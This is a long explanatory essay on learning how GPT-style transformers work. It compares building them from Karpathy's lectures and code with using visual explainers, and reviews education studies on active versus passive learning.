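This running $x$ is the residual stream from the opening vocabulary. Residual connections help keep the gradient from vanishing because micrograd's rule for addition copies the incoming slope to both inputs. The slope of $x+f(x)$ is therefore $1+f'(x)$, where $f'$ is the slope of the layer. If ten layers each have a slope of 0.1, a plain stack multiplies the gradient by $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth, while a stack with residual connections multiplies it by $1.1^{10}$, about 2.6.

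Layer normalisation takes very little new code for someone who has done the fourth lecture. Karpathy copies his batch normalisation class and changes one index, so that it averages over the 32 numbers at one position instead of over the batch. He then deletes the running averages, which the layer no longer needs. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) normalises after each addition. Karpathy instead normalises before attention and before the feed-forward network, an arrangement that is now more common. He also normalises once more before the output layer.

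The table gives his validation losses. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct character.

| Model | Validation loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 2.5 | 8% |
| One attention head | 2.4 | 9% |
| Four heads | 2.28 | 10% |
| Feed-forward network | 2.24 | 11% |
| Several blocks with residual connections | 2.08 | 12% |
| Layer normalisation | 2.06 | 13% |
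| Larger model | 1.48 | 23% |

These figures are a rough guide to the value of each part, because some rows include several changes and Karpathy seems to have trained each version once. When he added the first head, he also lowered the learning rate and trained for longer. The row for residual connections also includes more blocks, a wider feed-forward network and an extra matrix after each group of heads. The 0.02 improvement from layer normalisation is small enough to be partly luck, and he expects a bigger effect in a deeper network.

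The largest drop in loss comes from scaling up. The final model has six blocks, each with six heads, and vectors of 384 numbers, and it reads 256 characters instead of eight. Some of the gain must come from the longer context, because eight characters often don't cover two words. Karpathy also adds 20% dropout to limit memorising. Training took about 15 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and he would not attempt it on a laptop without shrinking the model. The output has speakers' names and lines of about the right length, but it makes no sense ("Oho, sent me you mighty lord").

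### Mistakes that run without an error

A learner who forgets the causal mask gets a misleadingly low loss. In a chunk of eight characters, the first seven positions can read the next character from the input, and only the last has to predict it. The average loss could therefore fall towards an eighth of its normal value, or roughly 0.3. The generated text is terrible because the next character isn't available during generation.

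Applying softmax along the wrong dimension is harder to notice. The scores form a square array, so PyTorch accepts either dimension. The wrong one divides each score by a total that includes later positions, so a little information leaks backward even with the mask in place.

One test catches both bugs. The learner runs the model on a chunk, changes the last character, runs it again, and checks that the outputs at all earlier positions are the same. Dropout has to be off, because it makes the outputs differ from run to run.

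Another easy mistake is to divide by the square root of the full vector length instead of the head size. The two are equal with one head of size 32, but after the change to four heads of size 8, the mistake halves every score, and the only symptom may be a slightly higher loss. Printing the standard deviation of the scores before training would reveal it.

Generation can fail with an error message, which is less of a problem. The position table has one row for each position in the context, so the program crashes when the text grows longer than the context. Karpathy fixes this by giving the model only the most recent characters.

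### Pieces of words instead of letters

The eighth lecture replaces single characters with the tokens that GPT models use. The learner writes a tokenizer, which converts text into token numbers and back. The tokenizer is a separate program with its own training text. It uses byte pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and merges the pair into a new token.

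Suppose the training text is "banana bandana". The most frequent pair is "a" and "n", which occurs four times, so "an" becomes a token. The pairs "b" and "an" and "an" and "a" then occur twice each, and merging the first gives "ban". "Banana" is now three tokens, "ban", "an" and "a", instead of six letters. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes and makes 50,000 merges. With one special token that marks the end of a document, it has 50,257 tokens.

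A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens, so a model with a fixed context can process more text at once. Karpathy shows that "hi there" becomes only three GPT-2 tokens. But each token needs its own vector, and the model no longer receives individual letters. Karpathy hopes someone will find a way to remove tokenization, which he says causes many odd behaviours of language models. Trouble with spelling is a good example, since the token number for "ban" doesn't indicate which letters it contains. His later project *nanochat* includes a training task for spelling words and counting letters.

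Losses from different tokenizers are not comparable, because predicting a whole word is harder than predicting its last letter. *nanochat* therefore reports bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the length of the original text. The Shakespeare model's loss of 1.48 per character is about 2.1 bits per byte.

### Counting the parameters

A learner can check a design by calculating the parameter count on paper and comparing it with the number the program prints. The table shows this check for microgpt, the 200-line program that generates names, and for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 blocks, vectors of 768 numbers and 1,024 positions.

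| Part | microgpt | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 27 × 16 = 432 | 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 16 × 16 = 256 | 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 |
| Attention | 4 × 16² = 1,024 | 12 × 4 × 768² = 28,311,552 |
| Feed-forward | 8 × 16² = 2,048 | 12 × 8 × 768² = 56,623,104 |
| Biases and normalisation | none | 121,344 |
| Output layer | 27 × 16 = 432 | shared with the token vectors |
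| Total | 4,192 | 124,439,808 |

Attention has four square matrices, for the queries, keys, values and the final mixing of the heads. The feed-forward network has two matrices, each four times as large as an attention matrix. A block therefore has about $12n^2$ parameters, where $n$ is the length of the vectors. The number of heads doesn't affect this count. The larger Shakespeare model has six blocks and vectors of length 384, which gives $6\times12\times384^2$, or 10.6 million parameters. This fits Karpathy's figure of about 10 million.

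GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into scores. A learner whose program prints 163 million has probably forgotten to share it, since a second copy adds 38.6 million. The output of an untrained model is another clue. As thecr7guy, in *GPT-2 implementation*, observed, an untrained model with the shared matrix repeats one token, while one without it produces gibberish. The repetition makes sense, because the residual stream still contains the current token's own vector, and that vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. (OpenAI's paper gave 117 million parameters for this model, which the company later corrected.)

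microgpt differs from the lecture's model in a few ways. It has no biases, and its simpler normalisation only divides each vector by its root mean square. It also has no mask. The program processes one token at a time and appends each new key and value to a list, so later tokens are not yet in the list when a head calculates its scores. Engineers call this list the KV cache. Large models use one when they generate text, to avoid recalculating the keys and values of everything that came before.

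microgpt reaches a loss of about 2.37, only a little better than the letter-pair table (2.45) and clearly worse than the three-letter network (2.10). It trains on just 1,000 names, about 3% of the file, and sees each one once, so this result is no reason to think attention doesn't work on names.

### Reproducing GPT-2

In *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*, learners train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They first write the network so that its parts match the names in OpenAI's released version, then load OpenAI's weights into it. If the model writes sensible English, the code is almost certainly right. They then start again from random weights, where the first loss should be about $\ln 50{,}257\approx10.8$.

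A large part of *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* is about making training faster. Once PyTorch has compiled the model into faster code, each training step takes 130 milliseconds. FlashAttention, a method that avoids writing the full array of attention scores to the GPU's main memory, reduces this to 96. Karpathy then enlarges the vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,304 tokens. The 47 extra tokens never occur in the text, but adding them reduces the time to 93 milliseconds, because 50,304 is divisible by 128 and GPUs work best on blocks of sizes like 128.

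The lecture also shows that not resetting the gradient, normally a bug, can be useful. GPT-2's batches are too large for the memory of most GPUs, but a program can run several small batches without a reset, let their gradients add up, and then take a single step. Engineers call this gradient accumulation. The learner has to divide each loss by the number of small batches so that the result is an average rather than a sum. With eight GPUs, each holds a copy of the model and works on different text, and the program averages their gradients before every step.

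According to the README of *build nanoGPT*, the code that goes with the lecture, the training run takes about an hour and costs about $10. Song spent $34, including set-up. Karpathy saved the code after each small change, so learners who get stuck can compare their code with his at the same stage. After 10 billion tokens of training, the model continues the prompt "Hello, I'm a language model," in fluent English that soon starts to ramble, and the samples after 40 billion tokens are not much better.

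### Which code to use

Karpathy has published several GPT programs, and older guides often point to ones that he no longer develops.

| Code | Purpose | Hardware and time | Approximate cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGPT | A readable GPT, about 300 lines | An ordinary computer for the small demonstrations | Free | Semi-archived |
| nanoGPT | Fast pre-training, two files of about 300 lines | Four days on eight A100s for GPT-2 small | $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour | Deprecated in November 2025 |
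| build-nanogpt | The code for the 2024 lecture | One hour on a rented machine, with eight GPUs in Song's run | $10 | Complete |
| nanochat | A whole chatbot, from tokenizer to web page | Two hours on eight H100s | $48 | Active |
| microgpt | The algorithm in 200 lines without libraries | One minute on a MacBook | Free | Complete |

SourcePulse's *minGPT by karpathy* lists minGPT as semi-archived. minGPT's successor, nanoGPT, "prioritizes teeth over education", according to its README. It uses the same model as the GPT lecture, but calculates queries, keys and values in one matrix product and handles all the heads at once. benzales reports in *nanoGPT* that the code reaches a loss of 1.47 on Shakespeare in about three minutes on an A100, while Karpathy's lecture code took about 15 minutes to reach 1.48. The batched code uses four-dimensional tensors, which make it much harder for a beginner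 to follow.

benzales also quotes the notice that Karpathy added in November 2025, which describes nanoGPT as "very old and deprecated" and directs people to nanochat. benzales still considers it the right place to learn pre-training. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to read the code, since it is far shorter than nanochat. It is a poor basis for a new project, though, because updates to PyTorch could break it and, as RepoPilot notes, there is no sign of ongoing development.

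nanochat covers every stage of making a chatbot. At its launch in October 2025 it had about 8,000 lines, and a four-hour run for about $100 produced a model that could hold a conversation, according to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. That model had about 561 million parameters. The project was still active in June 2026, when RepoPilot counted 12 active contributors.

Prices for "training GPT-2" vary because the runs target different versions of the model. The $10 run reproduces the smallest, with 124 million parameters, while the $48 run aims to match the largest, with about 1.6 billion. OpenAI trained the largest in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 per chip per hour, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard* document. nanochat matches that model's average score on 22 tests, but it is not a copy because it uses newer methods and better data.

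A learner can expect to spend a little more than $48. The $48 assumes a two-hour run at $24 an hour, but other parts of the same README still give three hours, which would cost $72. Interruptible machines can lower the price to about $15. A single GPU is simpler to set up and gives nearly the same result. It takes eight times as long, but the total cost is about the same. A version for ordinary computers finishes in tens of minutes, though Karpathy warns that the results are weak.

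For most people, the lecture's own code is the best to write, and microgpt is good to read afterwards because it has every step from the gradient engine to the generated names in one file. Karpathy also published microgpt in six stages that roughly follow the order of the course, from counting letter pairs to the full program. nanochat is more useful to someone who already understands the transformer and wants to see what happens after pre-training.

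### What a small model cannot show

The Shakespeare model has only been through a miniature version of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue documents. Even a much larger model at that stage doesn't reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because some documents on the internet do. Developers turn it into an assistant in post-training. They first train it on example conversations, which requires no new algorithm. Karpathy describes this step as swapping the documents and continuing to train.

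Reinforcement learning follows, and here the model trains on its own answers. A program, a person or another model gives each answer a reward, $r$. In one common form, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and the loss for each attempt is

$$L=-(r-\bar r)\,\ln p$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $p$ is the probability the model gave to that answer. Lowering this loss makes better-than-average answers more likely and worse ones less likely.

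If all the attempts fail, every $r$ equals $\bar r$, so the slopes are zero and the model learns nothing. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will almost always succeed at least once, but a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts will do so only 1.6% of the time. A learner could attach this code to the Shakespeare model and reward it for writing shorter lines, for example, but the model could not learn arithmetic this way because it would hardly ever produce a correct answer to reward.

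nanochat is large enough to run the whole process, but the results are modest. In the original $100 run, the model solved 4.6% of a set of school maths problems after training on conversations and 7.6% after reinforcement learning. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge it got 31%, where guessing would get 25%. Karpathy compares talking to the newer $48 model to talking to a kindergartener.

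Models that reason at length before answering are further out of reach. microgpt has a context of 16 tokens and the Shakespeare model has one of 256 characters, or about 45 words, so neither can fit a typical maths problem and its solution. The reasoning also has to be accurate. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual improvement in prediction can therefore look like an ability appearing suddenly, and someone who has only watched a small model's loss fall would have little idea when to expect it.

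Karpathy's Shakespeare model is far smaller than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. It has 10 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Its training text would be about 300,000 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Today's models also have parts that the lectures leave out, such as mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

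A small GPT that cannot follow instructions is unsuitable for studying many of the questions that bring people to AI safety, such as whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it appears to be under evaluation. To study these, researchers need to download a capable open-weight model or use a commercial one. The transformer code they wrote still helps them understand the downloaded model's layers, but most of the behaviour they want to study comes from training they could not afford to repeat.

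## What visual explainers show and what they leave out

A learner who writes a small GPT spends hours on attention before the model produces a readable line, whereas a visual explainer presents a working model that the learner only has to look at. Three well-known explainers present the same calculation differently. 3Blue1Brown's videos use geometry, Brendan Bycroft's "LLM Visualization" displays every number in a tiny model, and Georgia Tech's Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in the learner's browser.

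### Three presentations of attention

*Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of a 3Blue1Brown video, begins with the word "mole", which means different things in three phrases but starts with the same vector in each. It treats a vector as a direction in space. The vector for "tower" at first points in a general direction for tall things. If "Eiffel" comes before it, attention should turn the vector towards Paris and iron, and "miniature" should turn it away from tall things.

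The main example is the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest". An attention head matches nouns to their adjectives, and large dots on a grid mark the matches between "creature" and both "fluffy" and "blue". Sanderson and Sun point out that they made this example up and that the behaviour of a real head is much harder to work out. A viewer who misses the warning may expect every head to have a simple grammatical function. Viewers can pause to think, but they can't change anything in the example.

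Bycroft, a software engineer, says his visualisation shows the algorithm "down to every add & multiply". The model is a nano-GPT with about 85,000 parameters, roughly twenty times as many as microgpt, and it sorts six letters alphabetically, according to Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024). The learner steps through a text while a three-dimensional diagram moves, and can rotate the diagram, zoom in, or hover over a cell to see its value and how the model calculated it. The visualisation also shows larger models, such as GPT-3, beside the small one for scale.

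Bycroft's visual explainer doesn't let learners enter their own text. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) criticise this in *Transformer Explainer*, and also think that so much mathematical detail may overwhelm beginners. They built a rival tool, but both criticisms are fair. Bycroft included the detail deliberately, so that people could see the whole calculation at once.

In Transformer Explainer, the learner types a sentence and watches each token's vector flow from left to right through GPT-2, one block and one attention head at a time. Clicking on a part opens its calculation, and a 20-page text card guides beginners through the tool. The main controls affect the last step, in which the program picks the next token. One of them is temperature, $T$, which divides the scores before the softmax:

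$$p_i=\frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

A token whose score is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at $T=1$, 7.4 times at $T=0.5$ and 1.6 times at $T=2$. The learner can also restrict the choice to the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k), or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than $p$ (top-p). Moving the slider is a quick way to see what temperature, often called a creativity setting, actually does.

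Cho and colleagues show residual connections and layer normalisation only as lines and dots with short notes, because the instructors they consulted thought the details could overwhelm beginners. That is sensible for a first hour with a transformer, but a future interpretability researcher will have to learn about the residual stream elsewhere.

### Backpropagation gets less space

Bycroft's visualisation and Transformer Explainer show only inference, the forward calculation with already trained parameters, so the learner sees no loss, gradient or training step. *CNN Explainer*, an earlier Georgia Tech tool for image classifiers, also leaves these out. Students wanted to learn about training and backpropagation, but Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) left both for future work.

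3Blue1Brown covers backpropagation in its earlier chapters, about a network that recognises handwritten digits. Grant Sanderson first shows how a single training image should raise or lower the weights, then works through the calculus on a chain of single neurons. Learners apply the same chain rule when they code micrograd, but viewers write no code, so they don't practise resetting old gradients or finding the bug behind a wrong one.

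A newer animation, luma.gl's *llm network*, follows the gradients backwards through the feed-forward network and the attention head, and finishes with an optimiser update. It also shows a point moving down a three-dimensional loss surface, a tilted bowl with ripples drawn from a formula rather than from any language model's loss. Viewers can learn the order of the steps from the animation, but little about how training a real model will go.

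Visual explainers also show a model that works, so viewers don't have to notice that a starting loss of 27.9, for example, is far too high, or work out why.

### The causal mask, drawn and coded

The causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, is easy to draw. In Transformer Explainer, the learner clicks on attention and sees a square of scores, then a copy with the scores scaled and the cells for later tokens masked. A picture like this can be enough to convey the idea. *TransforLearn* (Gao, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a student who was confused about how a transformer avoids interference from later words, and who understood it from the triangular matrix in the tool.

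Writing the code doesn't guarantee an intuitive understanding of it. In *Understanding Causal Attention* (2023), a learner who had trained small transformers based on Karpathy's videos still had trouble grasping intuitively how the triangular mask works.

But writing the mask in code involves several decisions that the picture doesn't show. Thomas (2025) ran into most of them while working through Raschka's book in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 9*. The first is whether to apply the mask before or after the softmax. The book's simpler version applies softmax first and then sets the weights for later tokens to zero. In the example, this leaves the first token with a single weight of 0.26, so its output would be about a quarter of the proper size, while the last token's weights still add up to 1. The program therefore has to divide each row of weights by its new total.

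The book's better version works like Karpathy's, with minus infinity first and then a single softmax. Both versions give the same weights. If $s_j$ is the score for token $j$ and $Z$ is the softmax total over all the tokens, including the later ones, $Z$ cancels when the program rescales the row for token $i$:

$$\frac{e^{s_j}/Z}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_m}/Z}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_m}}$$

Thomas wondered why zero wouldn't work in place of minus infinity, and tried softmax on the scores 1, 2, 3, 0 and 0. Each zero received a weight of 0.03, because $e^0=1$. If a GPT learned scores of −5 for the three permitted tokens during training, the two that should be hidden would together get 99% of the weight.

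The learner next has to decide which way the softmax runs. Sanderson and Sun put the queries along the top of their grid, so each column adds up to 1 and the mask covers the lower left. Code usually puts the queries in rows. The softmax then runs across each row, as in Stack Overflow's *Masked self attention* (2024), and the mask covers the upper right. Both layouts are correct, but a learner who applies the video's column rule to code with queries in rows will get wrong weights and no error message.

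The learner also has to decide where the mask starts. PyTorch's `torch.triu` selects the upper triangle including the diagonal, so without `diagonal=1` the mask would hide every token from itself.

The table shows what each mistake does to the second of three tokens when all the real scores are zero.

| Code | Weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | |
| Zero instead of minus infinity | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | The model can use the token it should predict |
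| Mask after softmax, without rescaling | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | Outputs are too small early in the text |
| Mask covers the diagonal | 1, 0, 0 | The first token has nothing to attend to, and its output is "not a number" |
| Mask starts one place too late | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | The model can use the token it should predict |
| Softmax down the columns | 1/3, 1/2, 0 | The weights no longer add up to 1 |

Masking the diagonal ruins the loss immediately, so the learner will notice. The other four mistakes cause no obvious failure, but the test from the Shakespeare model catches all four. In that test, the learner changes the last character and checks that the earlier outputs stay the same.

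In a code-along course, the instructor makes these decisions, so a learner who only copies the line misses most of the benefit. To get that benefit, they have to write the mask from memory or break it on purpose. One student in the study by Gao and colleagues correctly guessed that dividing by $\sqrt d$ helps prevent vanishing gradients. The student wanted to see the results without the division to be more confident, but the tool didn't show them. In a notebook, the learner can delete the division and run the cell again.

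### Test scores and enjoyment

Studies of these tools often report how much people liked them, which is easier to measure than what they learned. The table compares the published studies of three of the tools above with a study of a similar tool for image transformers, from *ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Participants | Task | Test of understanding | Ratings |
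|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 90 beginners in three random groups | Up to 45 minutes with the tool, a blog post or a 3Blue1Brown video | Seven multiple-choice questions, without the material | Tool above both others for usability and engagement |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 beginners in two random groups, plus two more advanced students | Answering questions with the tool or blogs | Eight open questions, scored from 1 to 5 | High, from users of the tool only |
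| Wang and colleagues | 16 students | Exploring the tool while thinking aloud, in a 50-minute session | None | Above 6 out of 7 on all but one question |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Six students | About 20 minutes of guided and free exploration | None | 90 out of 100 for usability |

Cho and colleagues have the best evidence. People who used Transformer Explainer answered 73% of the quiz correctly, significantly more than either the blog group or the video group. They beat the video group on the overall structure of a transformer and the blog group on temperature and top-k. Their lead on attention fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. They did comparatively badly on the feed-forward network, the only topic without its own interactive elements. This fits the idea that interaction helps, although that question may have been harder.

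The study has several limitations. The team was testing its own tool, and two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives were co-authors. The team also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for failing checks on attention and effort. Some checks were questions about the material each person had studied, so they may have removed different kinds of people from each group. The quiz came straight after studying and didn't cover the detailed mathematics.

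The video group rated their understanding of transformers about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group rated theirs, but scored significantly lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding four out of five, then "didn't really remember the details" in the quiz. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) describes this kind of overconfidence as a known problem with explainer videos. In an earlier test of Transformer Explainer, 74% of 145 people preferred it to a blog post, but that doesn't show whether they learned more from it.

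In the study by Gao and colleagues, the tool group scored higher on seven of the eight questions. But participants could look things up as they answered, and the blogs didn't explain some of the answers, such as what is inside a feed-forward network, so the study partly measured which material covered more topics. Blog readers scored slightly higher, 3.75 against 3.25, on residual connections and normalisation, whose purpose their material explained.

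The other two studies can't show how much anyone learned. One *CNN Explainer* user's comment is more informative than the tool's high ratings. This student knew how to compute the layers but said, "I don't know why we compute them." Wang and colleagues suggested letting users replace the ReLU with a linear function to see what changes. Again, someone with the code could run that experiment immediately.

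### When an explainer is enough

The best argument for explainers is that they save time. The MIT reading group's preparatory videos take about two hours, and Cho and colleagues allowed at most 45 minutes for their tool, while "Zero to Hero" takes around 90 hours. Explainers also require no Python and no installation, so they are available to many people who would never start a programming course. Transformer Explainer has had more than 563,000 users, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*.

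Geometry can also reveal things that working code hides. Karpathy's program joins the outputs of several heads and multiplies the result by one matrix, which looks as if it blends the heads together. Sanderson and Sun instead describe each head as proposing its own change to a token's vector, and then add up the changes. With two heads, whose outputs are $o_1$ and $o_2$, the two descriptions are equal:

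$$\begin{pmatrix}o_1&o_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}W_1\\W_2\end{pmatrix}=o_1W_1+o_2W_2$$

The version on the right is more useful in interpretability because a researcher can use it to examine what a single head added to the residual stream. Someone could write the version on the left correctly without ever noticing that each head's contribution can be examined separately.

Explainers can also give learners an overview before they start coding. Four of the six people who tried *ViT-Explainer* said the step-by-step structure helped them see how the parts fit together, and one had previously thought of them as "separate pieces". Willison (2024), an experienced programmer, called the 3Blue1Brown attention video "by far the clearest explanation I've seen". An explainer probably makes later coding easier, though none of the four studies tested this. Watching the attention video first adds little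 time to the ten hours or so that Karpathy's GPT lecture takes.

For many people in AI governance, an explainer may be all they need. They should know, for example, that doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of cells in an attention pattern, from a million at 1,000 tokens to four million at 2,000, and that changing the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters. Since much of AI policy concerns training, 3Blue1Brown's earlier chapters are worth watching too. The same few hours should also help people who read interpretability research for its conclusions follow most of the diagrams.

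Learners will probably learn more if they predict each result before looking at it. One user of CNN Explainer expected a photo of a red pepper to produce high values in the red channel, switched to that photo, and found that it did. With Transformer Explainer, a learner can write down the token whose probability will rise most at a higher temperature, then move the slider to check.

A visual explainer is not enough preparation for judging whether an experiment's code is correct, because a paper's diagram of the causal mask would look the same even if the paper's code contained one of the mistakes in the table.

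## Whether building teaches more than watching

Karpathy thinks people find out whether they understand a program by building it. In October 2025, a day or two after he released nanochat, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "If I can't build it, I don't understand it," a line he believes comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. He argues that writing the code forces people to notice gaps in their understanding that they didn't know about. To learn from nanochat, he would keep the finished code on one monitor and rewrite it from the start on the other, looking at the original when necessary but never copying and pasting. He told listeners not to write blog posts or make slides instead.

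Later in the conversation he was less strict. He told Patel that explaining something to another person also shows him what he doesn't understand, and that people should do it more. Writing a good blog post is one way to do that. He also admitted that nanochat's finished code is hard to learn from. Programmers write a program in small pieces and extend them, and the final version doesn't show the order in which they did it, though his videos do.

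Building a neural network could be an excellent test of understanding without being the quickest way to acquire it, just as an exam can reveal what students don't know without teaching it to them. The silent bugs in attention code are a good reason to use building as a test. Education researchers have run many studies relevant to whether building is a good way to learn, though mostly in other subjects.

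### Practice questions and lecture videos

In *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (2015), Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues studied a free twelve-week online psychology course that Georgia Tech ran in 2013. Students could watch lectures, read text, and do short interactive exercises that gave hints and feedback. Of the 27,720 people who registered, 1,154 took the final exam, and 939 of those had signed up for the interactive material.

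Students who did more exercises had better quiz scores. In the statistical model, students who did one standard deviation more exercises had quiz totals 0.44 standard deviations higher. The same increase in videos watched or pages read went with a rise of only about 0.065. Researchers call this pattern the doer effect. Extra time doesn't explain the difference between exercises and reading, because these students spent less time on the exercises (21.6 hours on average) than on reading (25.0 hours).

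The students chose how to study, so the keenest or best prepared may simply have done more exercises. Koedinger and colleagues used software to search for cause-and-effect models consistent with the data, but they had no direct measure of motivation. Another of their comparisons shows how much such differences can matter. Students who signed up for the interactive material got 3.5 more questions right out of 40 on the final exam than students who didn't. When the researchers adjusted for the first quiz, education and other characteristics, in a smaller sample, the gap was 1.4.

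The model also gives reading a larger role than the figure of 0.065 suggests. In it, reading leads students to do more exercises, with a coefficient of 0.39, and to watch more videos, with one of 0.12. The total effect of reading on the quizzes is therefore about

$$0.065+0.39\times0.44+0.12\times0.065\approx0.24$$

which is more than half the effect of doing. Part of this may only reflect the layout of the course, since the exercises were on the same pages as the text.

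The quizzes also favoured students who did the exercises, because the same Carnegie Mellon project produced both. The results were more even on the final exam, which the lecturer wrote separately. The table compares students in the top quarter for watching, for doing, or for both. "Poor" and "excellent" mean the bottom and top quarters of scores.

| Students who did a lot of | Excellent on quizzes | Poor on final | Excellent on final |
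|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 5% | 38% | 15% |
| Exercises only | 42% | 13% | 16% |
| Both | 52% | 0% | 31% |

The exercises seem to have kept students from doing badly, but doing very well usually required the lectures too. The pattern was similar when heavy reading replaced heavy watching, so students probably needed the information rather than the video.

Later studies controlled better for motivation by comparing a student's practice on the unit being tested with the same student's practice on other units. Diligent students practise a lot on every unit, so if diligence were the whole explanation, practice on other units would predict the score about as well. *The Doer Effect*, a replication from 2021, used this approach with final-exam data from a large online university and again found evidence that practice causes learning. *The Doer Effect at Scale* extended the work to 18,546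 students in seven courses. This is better evidence than a plain correlation, but a student who finds one unit especially interesting may both practise it more and learn it more easily. VitalSource, which published both papers, sells courseware with built-in practice questions, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

The pattern also appears outside rich countries and computer-based courses. *Does the Doer Effect Exist Beyond WEIRD Populations?* (2024) reports a similar association among 234 students in Uganda, who listened to lectures on community radio and answered multiple-choice questions by phone.

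However, "doing" in the psychology course meant an exercise that took about three minutes and gave immediate feedback. Pausing Karpathy's video to work out a slope and then checking the answer is much closer to that than copying his code for an hour.

### Trying a problem before seeing the solution

An experiment with 149 students in Harvard physics classes came closer to a code-along lecture. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students to one of two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one room had a polished lecture and the other had active teaching. The rooms swapped methods for the second class, on fluids, so every student experienced both.

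Everyone had the same handout, with blanks for the solutions to example problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students listened and filled in the answers. This is very similar to typing Karpathy's code as he types it. In the active class, students first tried the problem in small groups while the instructor walked around and helped, then received the same full solution.

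Students took a 12-question multiple-choice test at the end of each class. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class would score higher than about 68% of students in the lecture. But students felt they had learned less from the active class, by 0.56 standard deviations, and they preferred the lecture.

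Both groups received the same solutions, so the difference came from the attempt, along with the discussion and help that accompanied it. Karpathy seems to agree that the attempt matters, since he told Patel that it would be wasteful to present a solution before the student has had a chance to guess. In a recorded lecture, though, the solution usually follows within seconds, so viewers have to pause the video to guess first.

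The experiment is a limited guide to studying alone. The students had classmates and an instructor to help them, and they took the test immediately, so the results don't show what they remembered a month later. They were in the twelfth week of a physics course, so they were not complete beginners.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between confidence and learning. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues varied how smoothly an instructor delivered a 31-minute video lecture. The smoother version made students more confident without teaching them more. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot.

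Medical students, by contrast, felt they had learned more from the active session in the randomised trial in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. This may be because a degree and a year of medical school had made them better at judging their own learning. An experienced software engineer may likewise be a better judge than a first-year student, at least about code.

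Karpathy is a fluent and likeable lecturer, so people who watch him without pausing may well overestimate how much they have learned. The self-ratings from ARENA and the confidence of video viewers in Cho and colleagues' study may also overstate how much people learned.

### Animations of algorithms

Computer scientists have made animations of sorting, searching and other algorithms for decades, and *Algorithm Visualization* reviews a long-running debate about whether they work. Teachers and students consistently like them, but some experiments found that they improved learning and others found no significant difference.

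Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002) compared 24 experiments in *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* to try to explain the disagreement. In 11 of them, students using a visualisation did significantly better than students using a different version or none. The reviewers concluded that what students did with a visualisation mattered more than what it showed. Benefits were more common in experiments where one group had more to do, such as entering its own data or answering questions, than in experiments that compared one kind of picture with another. Counting significant results is crude, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, but the conclusion fits the doer effect well.

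Byrne et al. (1999) tested one of these activities, predicting what the algorithm will do next. Students who made predictions while watching an animation learned more, but so did students who made them from still diagrams. The predictions may therefore have helped more than the animation. People who learn from a book or a paper can make predictions too, so they may get the same benefit.

Animations may still have advantages that a short experiment misses. Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor (2001), in *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids*, observed students using animations in a setting more like homework. They thought animations would be more useful there than in an exam-style test, because students can switch between an animation and their other materials. Animations may also help most when there is a lot to keep track of. *Empirical evidence that algorithm animation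 promoted understand of distributed algorithms* describes a clear benefit for algorithms that run on several computers at once.

More recently, *Evaluating Algorithm Visualizations, Debuggers, and Execution Toward Helping Students Understand Code* compared a visualisation with a debugger, a tool for running a program step by step and inspecting its variables. In this randomised experiment, 421 undergraduates generally did about equally well with either, though there were some signs that the visualisation helped more as the code became more complex. A transformer's attention layer is fairly complex code for a newcomer, so watching an explainer before the GPT lecture is reasonable. But the experiment tested how well students understood existing code, not how well they could write their own.

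### When beginners should look at the answer

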